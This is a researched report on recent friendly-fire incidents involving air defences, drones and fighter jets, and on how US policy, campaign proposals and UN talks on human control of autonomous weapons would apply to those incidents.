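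What happened to the people involved is less clear. Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025. According to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (Military.com, 2025), the Navy called this a regular change of command. Some later articles say the Navy "relieved" him, which can mean a routine replacement or a dismissal. A senior official said the Navy had taken action across all the operators involved, from making people requalify for their posts to proceedings under military law, but refused to publish the results. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to know the root causes and who had been held accountable.

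There seems to be no public assessment of whether the new software and training work. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense would not claim "full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that could happen. The repairs should help most if they stop replies from friendly aircraft from getting lost. But the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, and experiments on complacency suggest that more reliable equipment could deepen that habit.

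It would also help if Aegis alerted the crew when its identification systems were not working. An aircraft that does not reply calls for a very different decision from a fault that blocks replies, but the two evidently looked the same on Gettysburg. An alert would leave the choice with the captain, who would know that he needed to ask someone by voice before firing. If Aegis instead blocked launches whenever IFF was faulty, a ship with a broken receiver would be defenceless against real missiles.

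## Misidentification among drones and crewed jets, 2024 to 2026

The Super Hornets that USS Gettysburg fired at carried IFF transponders, but faults on the cruiser kept its crew from identifying them. Most of the small drones that soldiers and border guards fly have no military transponder, because one adds weight, uses power and costs money, and because armies are reluctant to put secret codes on an aircraft they expect to lose over enemy territory. Larger drones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, can carry one.

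### What silence means when most friends are silent

How much a crew can learn from a missing IFF reply depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. Suppose that one friendly jet in a hundred has a dead transponder, that hostile aircraft never answer, and that a crew starts by thinking an object is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. The odds that it is hostile after a failed query are

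odds before × (chance that an enemy is silent ÷ chance that a friend is silent)

For jets, this gives odds of 1 × (1 ÷ 0.01), or 100 to 1, that the object is hostile. If nine in ten friendly drones have no transponder, the odds for a drone are 1 × (1 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.1 to 1, so a missing signal raises the chance that it is hostile only from 50% to about 53%. Crew members who trained on jets may still treat the missing signal as strong evidence.

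Speed and height don't help much either. They can separate a ballistic missile from a jet, but friendly and hostile drones often fly equally low and slowly, and both sides may use similar models. Defenders can therefore also mistake a hostile drone for a friendly one. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports that US forces might have taken it for one of their own drones returning to base. The case is included for comparison, because the error was not firing. People on Gettysburg wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Those at Tower 22 may have been right to expect a friendly drone, but they still needed a way to tell whether the approaching drone was the one they expected.

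Defenders also have far more objects to judge. *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (Corpi, 2026) reports more than 27,000 drone incursions near the Mexican border in 2024, or about 74 a day. Defenders can't afford to fire an expensive missile at every cheap drone, so armies want weapons that cost little to use. The laser that American soldiers now use on the border costs about $3 a shot, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. The price of missiles forced commanders in the 1950s to choose their targets carefully, but at $3 a shot, a crew's only reason to wait is the risk of hitting the wrong thing.

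### The frigate Hessen, February 2024

The German frigate Hessen went to the Red Sea in February 2024 with an EU mission that protects merchant ships from the Houthis. On the evening of 26 February, the crew fired two SM-2 missiles at a drone they could not identify. Both missed. The German defence ministry acknowledged two days later that the drone had not been hostile, and German press reports identified it as an American Reaper. According to those reports, its transponder was not transmitting and technical faults brought down both missiles.

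The ship's radar and computers found and tracked the drone, but people apparently decided to fire. They reportedly first checked with allied forces in the area, none of which claimed the drone. This may be because the Reaper was flying for a separate American operation whose flights the EU mission did not know about.

Hessen's crew looked for information beyond their own radar, which the Patriot crew in the Tornado case could not easily do. They probably also had more time, since a propeller drone flying at 300 km an hour takes six minutes to cover 30 km. But the check could work only if the people they asked knew about every friendly drone, and the fact that nobody has claimed a drone is much weaker evidence than confirmation that it is not friendly. The Reaper survived because the missiles failed, so this near miss is no evidence that the crew's supervision worked.

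### Ukraine's F-16, August 2024

A Ukrainian F-16 crashed on 26 August 2024 during a Russian bombardment, killing its pilot. It was the first reported loss of an F-16 that Western countries had given Ukraine, about a month after the jets arrived. *Ukrainian president fires air force commander after fatal F-16 crash* (Novikov and Arhirova, 2024) reports that Mariana Bezuhla, the deputy head of parliament's defence committee, blamed a Patriot missile, citing unnamed sources. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, accused her of defaming the air force and discrediting American arms manufacturers. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed him the same day.

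The air force did not directly deny that a Patriot had hit the jet, and American experts joined the investigation. Neither the lack of a denial nor the dismissal proves that a Patriot hit it. An air force may refuse to discuss a crash during an investigation, and Zelenskyy spoke about the dismissal only in general terms, mentioning the need to protect soldiers and strengthen command. In March 2026, *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) still described the Patriot shot, and the poor coordination between units said to have caused it, as a claim.

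The claim is plausible. Ukrainian officials said that F-16s shot down Russian missiles that same week, and a jet chasing a cruise missile may fly close behind it at a similar speed. A battery firing at the missile would then have two fast objects close together in front of it, much as Yugiri's gun did in 1996. Newdick adds that Russia and Ukraine use many of the same aircraft and air-defence systems, and that their aircraft often fly low, which leaves less time to react.

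The crash is a suspected case of friendly fire. Even if a Patriot did hit the jet, it isn't publicly known whether the battery was in automatic mode, whether anyone had told its crew where the F-16 was, or what their screen showed. The crash therefore can't support any conclusion about how automated the shot was.

### A laser shot in Texas, February 2026

Soldiers used a laser to shoot down a small US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The American military has acknowledged the incident. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) identifies the weapon as LOCUST, made by the American company AeroVironment. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace.

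The shot was more likely fired on Wednesday 25 February than on Thursday 26 February, the date Funk and Toropin (2026) give in their Associated Press report. Altman and Newdick report that officials confirmed on Thursday evening that it had happened the day before, and Shepardson's *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents* (2026), published by Reuters, also gives Wednesday.

LOCUST automatically tracks a target and keeps a concentrated beam on parts of the aircraft, according to AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*. CBS News, which visited a unit later in the year, reports that soldiers aim and fire it with a game controller while watching a camera feed. If the February crew worked the same way, LOCUST resembled Patriot in semi-automatic mode, because it could not fire until a person acted.

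The camera let the crew check a target without relying on radar, but it was probably much less useful than it would have been on Yugiri, because even a sharp picture of a small drone may not show who owns it.

CBP had not told the military that it was flying a drone in the area, a Pentagon official told the Daily Herald, citing an initial assessment. The official was describing another agency's mistake, and the soldiers could presumably have asked CBP themselves. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they were under attack or had only seconds to decide. A shared list of flights would have been a better safeguard than a more attentive operator.

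The two agencies had good reason to expect confusion. About two weeks before soldiers fired on CBP's drone, CBP staff had used the same kind of laser, a LOCUST lent by the Army, against what they thought was a Mexican cartel's drone. Several news reports identified the object as a Mylar balloon, so CBP had probably misidentified it. The FAA, which had not finished reviewing the laser's safety, closed the airspace around El Paso's airport for seven to eight hours. Public reports do not give the total number of shots that month, so an error rate cannot be calculated from them.

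On 13 March, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate both incidents. The week before, the FAA and the Pentagon had said they were already testing high-energy lasers in New Mexico. After the tests, the FAA concluded that the lasers did not increase the risk to the flying public. The Army was using LOCUST again by 25 August and destroyed 11 drones in ten days. AVweb describes new coordination to protect civilian aircraft, pilots and air traffic services, which is a different problem from telling an agency's drone from a smuggler's. None of the 11 has been reported as friendly, but there is no detailed public account of how soldiers established whose they were.

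### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2 March 2026 (comparison case)

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the third day of the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives the time as 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait (11:03 p.m. on 1 March on the US East Coast) and says "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

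The term "air defenses" can include fighters as well as missiles on the ground. The next day, people familiar with the incident said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single F/A-18 had shot down all three jets, but Binnie (2026) called this claim uncorroborated in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*.

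The physical evidence fits a fighter's missile better than a Patriot's. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. Images appeared to show one F-15E spinning down with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that specialists who studied images concluded that an F/A-18's missile had hit at least one of the jets. The unnamed sources may all be repeating the same early findings, so two news reports don't count as independent confirmation. Even so, a Kuwaiti fighter is the most likely cause.

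An Iranian account adds little. On 17 June, three men said on Iranian state television that they had bombed Camp Buehring, an American base in Kuwait, from two F-5 jets, flying below 50 feet to avoid radar. They claimed the raid had confused the Kuwaitis so badly that a Kuwaiti jet shot down the F-15Es. Central Command's mention of Iranian aircraft gives some support to the claim of a raid. But the men had good reason to claim credit, and the press had been reporting the F/A-18 theory since March. They also dated their raid to the second day of the war, but the F-15Es went down on the third day, Kuwait time.

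The investigation had produced no public result by the autumn. Valduga wrote on 24 September that the available information still did not fully explain the mistaken identification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a summary for members of Congress updated on 5 October, attributes the three losses to friendly fire without giving a cause. Friendly fire accounts for three of the four F-15Es it lists as destroyed in the war.

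Some commentators blamed automation anyway. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) appeared on 5 March and linked the losses to a dispute between the US defence secretary and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons. The article acknowledges the F/A-18 report but claims "the general consensus" pointed to a Patriot, without naming anyone who held that view. Two days earlier, Air & Space Forces Magazine's sources had moved away from ground fire as the explanation. The article contains no evidence that AI was involved, and its author concedes that the cause might never be known. Patriot's mistakes in 2003 made it reasonable to suspect the system at first, but they are not evidence of what caused the 2026 losses.

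If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, he should have had better ways to identify the jets than a crew in a closed shelter would. The former pilot said the usual procedure is to send an IFF query, then check visually if there is no friendly reply. He thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and pointed out that the lack of a reply does not by itself justify an attack. It is not known whether the F-15Es' IFF was on.

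Fear may have made the pilot quicker to fire. The previous day, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. An Army report later found that radar had not detected the drone and no alarm had sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). A pilot who knew the radars had missed one attacker might reasonably doubt an assurance that the sky was clear.

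If one pilot shot down all three jets, he also repeated the mistake. He could have reconsidered before each new shot, but someone who has decided that one aircraft in a group is hostile will probably judge the others the same way. It is not known whether a ground controller had sent him after the jets. If a command centre's computer had labelled them hostile, automation would have contributed to the mistake, although a person would still have chosen to fire.

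### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 14 April 1994 (comparison case)

An earlier mistake by fighter pilots is documented in much more detail. Two American F-15s patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser as part of a relief operation for Kurdish refugees.

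Newdick describes how each check failed. The F-15 pilots found two helicopters on radar and tried to identify them electronically but failed. They reported this twice to an American radar plane, whose crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but didn't tell them. The pilots then flew past each helicopter once to look at it, which investigators later judged insufficient. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters with short wings that carry weapons. The Black Hawks' external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds. The lead pilot shot down one and told his wingman to shoot down the other.

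Lack of time does not explain this well. The F-15s were faster than the helicopters, and in Newdick's account nobody was attacking the pilots. They could see the aircraft and had the authority to hold fire. They could also have made another pass or asked the radar plane directly whether any friendly helicopters were flying. The wingman might have objected, but he acted on his leader's identification, so his agreement was not an independent check. The most useful information was aboard the radar plane. Similarly, the controllers at Srinagar in 2019 probably knew about the Indian helicopter that their own air force shot down.

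A human decision is therefore a weak safeguard when the person lacks the crucial fact or looks only long enough to confirm a suspicion. More automation, which some people see as the answer, would not necessarily have helped in 1994, because a computer with the same failed IFF query and no record of the Black Hawks' flight would also have had little reason to hold fire. A better safeguard would have been for the radar plane's crew to say what they knew, whether a person or a computer made the final decision.

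The record leaves out mistakes that pilots and air-defence crews prevented, so it can't show whether pilots or automated systems make fewer errors. Their jobs also differ, because a pilot can sometimes fly closer to look at a target, which isn't an option for a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile.

### A Russian helicopter and the question of AI

Crews of piloted aircraft may be making more errors because they have to hunt drones. On 1 October 2026, a Russian Su-35 fighter reportedly shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter near Voronezh during a Ukrainian drone attack, killing its crew of three. Censor.NET's *Russian Su-35 fighter jet shoots down Mi-8 helicopter near Voronezh* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites Russian media, says the fighter's crew mistook the helicopter for a drone. It also relays a claim that the Mi-8 had begun to take off after the drone warning, so an attempt to get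 it to safety may have led to the mistake.

Centrum.cz's *To se Rusům nepovedlo* (2026), a Czech account, traces the report to an unofficial Telegram channel and notes that no independent or official source has confirmed it, so it needs caution. The mistake is plausible, because a low-flying helicopter can resemble a drone to a pilot searching for slow targets at night. If the report is true, the Su-35's crew made the error, and a reliable message about the helicopter's movements might have prevented it.

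None of these incidents is a confirmed case of friendly fire by a weapon that selected its target with machine learning. Such a weapon recognises objects using patterns its software learned from examples, whereas engineers wrote Patriot's criteria directly. Developers have applied machine learning to interceptor drones and gun turrets. But LOCUST's crew apparently chose their target themselves, Hessen's crew decided to fire after asking their allies, and the evidence from Kuwait suggests that a pilot was responsible.

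The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that these weapons are safe. An interceptor that destroys a friendly drone usually kills nobody, and an army that loses many drones to jamming and accidents may not investigate another loss. The mistake in Texas became public after the FAA restricted the airspace and members of Congress complained. Over a battlefield, the drone's operator might record it as missing.

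## Rules on human control of weapons, 2012 to 2026, applied to the incidents

In most of these incidents a person decided to fire or had the power to stop the shot. Governments, campaigners and the Red Cross have argued for more than a decade about what the rules should require of that person. They mostly have future weapons in mind, but Patriot and Aegis can already select and attack a target by themselves, so past shootdowns can be used to test the wording of the rules.

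### The American directive

The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to leave commanders and operators with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", so the phrase could cover both a person who approves each target and one who switches a system on and watches it.

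The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, Patriot is autonomous in automatic mode and semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode. Approving a symbol on a screen also counts as selecting a target under this wording, even if the operator does not know what the symbol represents.

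Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version of the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, because the directive defines an operator as a person. The organisation's complaints about secrecy and waivers are more serious. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

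The directive also contains more specific duties, which are more relevant to air defence than the phrase about judgement. Displays must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and must give "transparent feedback on system status". Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must train crews to understand a system's limitations under realistic conditions. Once a weapon is in service, they must watch for changes in its surroundings that require new tests.

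These rules are meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. Shooting down a friendly jet clearly counts. The directive accepts some risk of this because the only way to eliminate it is never to fire.

### Why air defences can skip the senior review

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot, and a saturation attack brings more targets than people can handle one by one. The exemption covers the static defence of installations with people in them and the defence of crewed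 platforms such as ships. It is debatable whether a Patriot battery moving forward with an army counts as "static" defence.

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 wording was slightly different and allowed such weapons to select any targets except humans. Neither version seems to rule out crewed aircraft, since the weapon selects the aircraft, not the people inside. The 2023 revision also extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, if it defended itself against equipment and not people.

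The exemption probably exists because Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis had offered automatic firing for decades by 2012, and because a ship facing several missiles at once may have no other defence. The conditions also limit the danger, since the weapon attacks objects, protects a particular place and has an operator who can intervene. The argument is strong for a ship's gun in open sea but weaker for Patriot, which fires at long range into airspace that friendly aircraft also use.

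Air defences that skip the review must still meet the requirements on training, testing and displays. But these weapons, which have a record of shooting down friendly aircraft, miss one of the review's checks. Before development, reviewers must verify that a weapon's logic for selecting targets, together with the plan for using it, "accounts for risks to non-targets". This check addresses the problem of a descending jet meeting the criteria for a missile more directly than any other part of the directive.

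### Meaningful human control and the Red Cross position

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a machine should not use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not exercising control. The second point applies equally to semi-automatic and automatic modes.

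In a 2016 paper, the group set out what control requires: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. This list is more useful than "appropriate" because it names things an investigator can look for, but it gives no thresholds. People who accept the phrase can still disagree about whether a Patriot crew with one minute and one radar had enough time and information.

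Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use these weapons. They would also require human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated its main demands in November 2026.

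Existing air defences would mostly fall under the ICRC's restrictions, not its bans. Phalanx fits the restrictions fairly well, since it attacks fast objects close to a ship. Patriot is harder to place because its false tracks in 2003 surprised crews, although its user could still say roughly where and against what it would fire. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who study such systems, argue that decades of accepting them have lowered the standard of human control.

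### The draft text in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026.

The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' draft from December, includes a clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether control could sometimes come before the system selects and engages a target. If so, a crew could satisfy the clause by setting sensible criteria and then switching to automatic mode. Automatic mode cannot satisfy the clause if it requires a person to judge each target.

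Reaching Critical Will reports that the chair later moved the clause from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also mentioned autonomous functions, including self-protection, that a person has authorised beforehand. Other delegations also opposed the language on human control, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

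The chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. News reports give the date as 5 September because the talks ran past midnight. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) noted that the text had not yet been published, so early descriptions came largely from people involved in the talks.

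InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports the agreed definition as one or more weapons that can together, without human intervention, identify, select and engage a target with force. Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit this definition, but a system whose operator approves each target does not. A treaty based on it would therefore probably not cover the shots fired at the Tornado and from Gettysburg.

The report from the UN talks affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the draft, and the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC (2026) had supported those requirements in August as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks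 into practice. The United States also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

The final report is also limited to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that this law already applies to autonomous weapons. The law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to protect civilians, but it has much less bearing on a crew that mistakenly shoots down an allied military jet. Even a binding treaty on these terms might therefore reduce friendly fire only indirectly, by improving how crews supervise their weapons.

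### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished early on the 21st. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

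The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. This is a firmer task than the group had before, but nobody has yet accepted a new legal duty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding agreement.

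In October, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The committee can pass resolutions by majority, so opponents could not block this one as they could in Geneva. States can also support "an instrument" more easily than a binding treaty, which may explain why the total was so much higher than 100.

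### The directive and the AI developers

In February 2026, the US defence department fell out with the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) connects the dispute to disagreement about what "fully autonomous weapons" means. In June, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that bars companies from disabling AI models after the military has deployed them, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring says the memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policies.

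A company's power to switch off a model affects which systems the military can use, but no company could use it in time to save one aircraft, as an operator might by aborting a missile. The memorandum bears more directly on supervision because it also orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the update was due in early September. No revised version appears to have become public by early December.

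Another American document, the military's targeting doctrine, suggests which way the policy may go. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine was revised in April to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the doctrine's account, a person has initiated the action until now. The change is much like switching Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

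Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Whether the Pentagon follows its existing guidance is a separate problem. Congress's auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026).

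### Three shootdowns under these rules

The directive did not exist in 2003, so applying it to the two Patriot cases is hypothetical. It had been in force for 12 years when Gettysburg fired, and its current version for almost two years.

| Case | Was a human decision formally present? | Requirement that went unmet | Would meeting it have prevented the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Yes, the crew decided to fire | Training in the system's limitations | Possibly, if the crew had then waited |
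| F/A-18 | Only in part: an officer ordered the launchers ready | A clear display of what the system will do | Probably the automatic shot, but perhaps not a deliberate one |
| Gettysburg | Yes, the captain decided and an admiral's staff could veto | Feedback on system status | Probably, if the crew had then checked by voice |

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" would have done little to protect the Tornado. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire and about a minute to think, which a defence official could reasonably have called appropriate. The duty to teach crews a system's limitations is more demanding. The Army's training had left out Patriot's known tendency to misclassify tracks, and a crew who knew about it would have had more reason to wait.

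Article 36's requirement for accurate information about a weapon's surroundings comes closer to addressing the cause. The battery had no proper link to its battalion and had left one set of IFF codes unloaded. Applied strictly, the requirement would have kept the battery from firing on its own judgement, but this would also have left the troops it protected more exposed to real missiles. The directive's "feedback on system status" might have drawn attention to the missing codes, but it would not have shown the crew where friendly aircraft were. A better way to deactivate the system would have made no difference, because the crew fired on purpose.

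The F/A-18 case is the hardest to describe as a human decision. If Riggs and Hawley are right about the order, the officer in the coordination centre decided to prepare the launchers, and the computer turned that into an attack. The directive's display requirement addresses this mistake almost exactly. A clear warning that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready could have made him hesitate, and would have done no harm in a real attack. He might still have ordered a launch moments later, since two batteries had reported the same missile.

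The directive defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but it sets no minimum time for them to do so. Patriot could meet this definition on paper because it had an abort control, though operators had only a few seconds to use it.

A minimum time for supervisors to check a track would be hard to set. Suppose a rule guaranteed them 20 seconds, and an interceptor needed 30 seconds to reach its target. A crew who detected a missile 60 seconds before impact could obey the rule with 10 seconds to spare. With only 40 seconds, they could not both obey the rule and defend themselves. The exemption for time-critical attacks exists for the second situation, but it does not help determine which situation a crew is in when the missile may not be real.

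Monitoring could have helped earlier. The directive now requires the services to notice when a change in a weapon's surroundings calls for new testing, and crews in Kuwait and Jordan had seen false missiles before the invasion. Tests might not have found the cause in a few weeks, but they might at least have led someone to tell the crews in Kuwait what the battery in Jordan had experienced.

**USS Gettysburg.** A rule that people must keep authority over lethal force would have changed nothing on Gettysburg, because the captain made the decision to fire and the admiral's staff could overrule it. The watch team did not know that the cruiser's IFF was malfunctioning. Judging by the published findings, they lacked the "transparent feedback on system status" that the directive requires. That feedback would have given the captain a reason to check by voice before the first shot, though the false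 belief that every friendly aircraft had landed might still have misled him.

The words dropped from the Geneva draft, including "reliability", are also relevant to this incident. A crew can't rely on IFF that works intermittently, and an explanation of why the computer had marked a track "unknown" might have revealed the missing messages. But a treaty requirement for reliability would not by itself have fixed the equipment. The directive already required rigorous testing and trained operators, yet the Navy sent the cruiser into combat with known IFF faults and after a shortened group exercise.

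The ability to intervene mattered more for the second missile, because by then there were signs that the targets were friendly. As the rules on supervision would require, the admiral's staff had the formal power to order a ceasefire, but they did not use it in time. More practice at stopping an engagement, which the directive's training provisions could support, might have helped them give the order sooner, though perhaps not before the second launch.

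## Competing lessons from the record

Rules such as the American directive are based on the assumption that a trained person with time and information can prevent a wrong shot. Researchers who have studied the same shootdowns disagree about how far that is true. Some think people already control these weapons in name only, while others think people cause the errors and machines should do more. A third group focuses on the organisation around the weapon. Another defensible approach is to accept that errors will happen and limit the harm each can do.

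### Control in name only

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that air defences have made human control meaningless in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate about a target, because the systems are too fast and too complex. Control has also come to mean less as successive upgrades have handed tasks to the computer. Bode and Watts call the result a norm, an unspoken understanding among armed forces of what role for a person is acceptable. They think this norm, which nobody negotiated, undercuts the attempt in Geneva to agree on a stricter one. At least 89 militaries use air defences, so the norm could have spread widely.

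Part of Bode and Watts's evidence is a catalogue of 28 systems: 11 short-range weapons, 11 that defend a wider area and six that stop ballistic missiles. At least 60 states have operated them. Bode and Watts traced how automation grew in each system and, where they could, recorded how quickly it reacts in automatic mode and how many targets it can handle at once. Many of the short-range weapons take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten, and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts then examined four sets of failures in detail: Iran Air 655, flight 752, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a Buk missile brought down in July 2014.

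The catalogue draws on manufacturers' publicity, government releases, think-tank reports and the press, and presents its entries as indicative. A reaction time shows what a weapon can do in automatic mode. How often crews use that mode depends on rules of engagement that governments seldom publish. The case studies are all disasters, so they cannot show how often human control worked.

The best evidence for the norm comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2020 it wrote that Phalanx and the Israeli system Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions and let a person override them. If even these campaigners accept Phalanx, a gun that can fire seconds after it detects a target, air defences have probably lowered expectations of human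 control.

Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* suggests that people can also exercise control earlier, when they design a weapon or authorise its use in a particular area. On this view, a six-second reaction time is acceptable if people have already settled what the gun may fire at. Bode and Watts reply that control at the moment of use is decisive. The Tornado case supports them. Engineers had exercised control years before by setting criteria that happened to fit a descending jet, and only someone who knew what was flying that night could have corrected the mistake.

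The F/A-18 case supports them too, whichever account of it is right, because in both a person acted but nobody checked the track. Riggs and Hawley describe an order that set off an automatic shot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), according to which an operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny".

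Still, "meaningless" is too strong for human supervision of Patriot as a whole. Alpha Battery's officers examined the false track of the other Hornet and held their fire. They had the time and data to do so, and they met the conditions Bode and Watts set: operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it fails, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the computer's decision.

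### People as the weak link

The speed that worries Bode and Watts leads others to want more automation. Bode and Watts quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that there was "no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could reduce civilian casualties in war. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* objects that people interpret "meaningful human control" in widely varying ways, and in its title proposes "meaningful human certification" instead. That would presumably mean proving how well a weapon performs before anyone uses it.

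Two of the comparison cases support this view. The Vincennes's radar correctly measured the airliner's climb, but the crew reported that it was descending. Better sensors and a computer that announced "climbing" might have saved the airliner. Over Kuwait in 2026, a pilot probably shot down three allied jets despite being able to fly closer and look at them.

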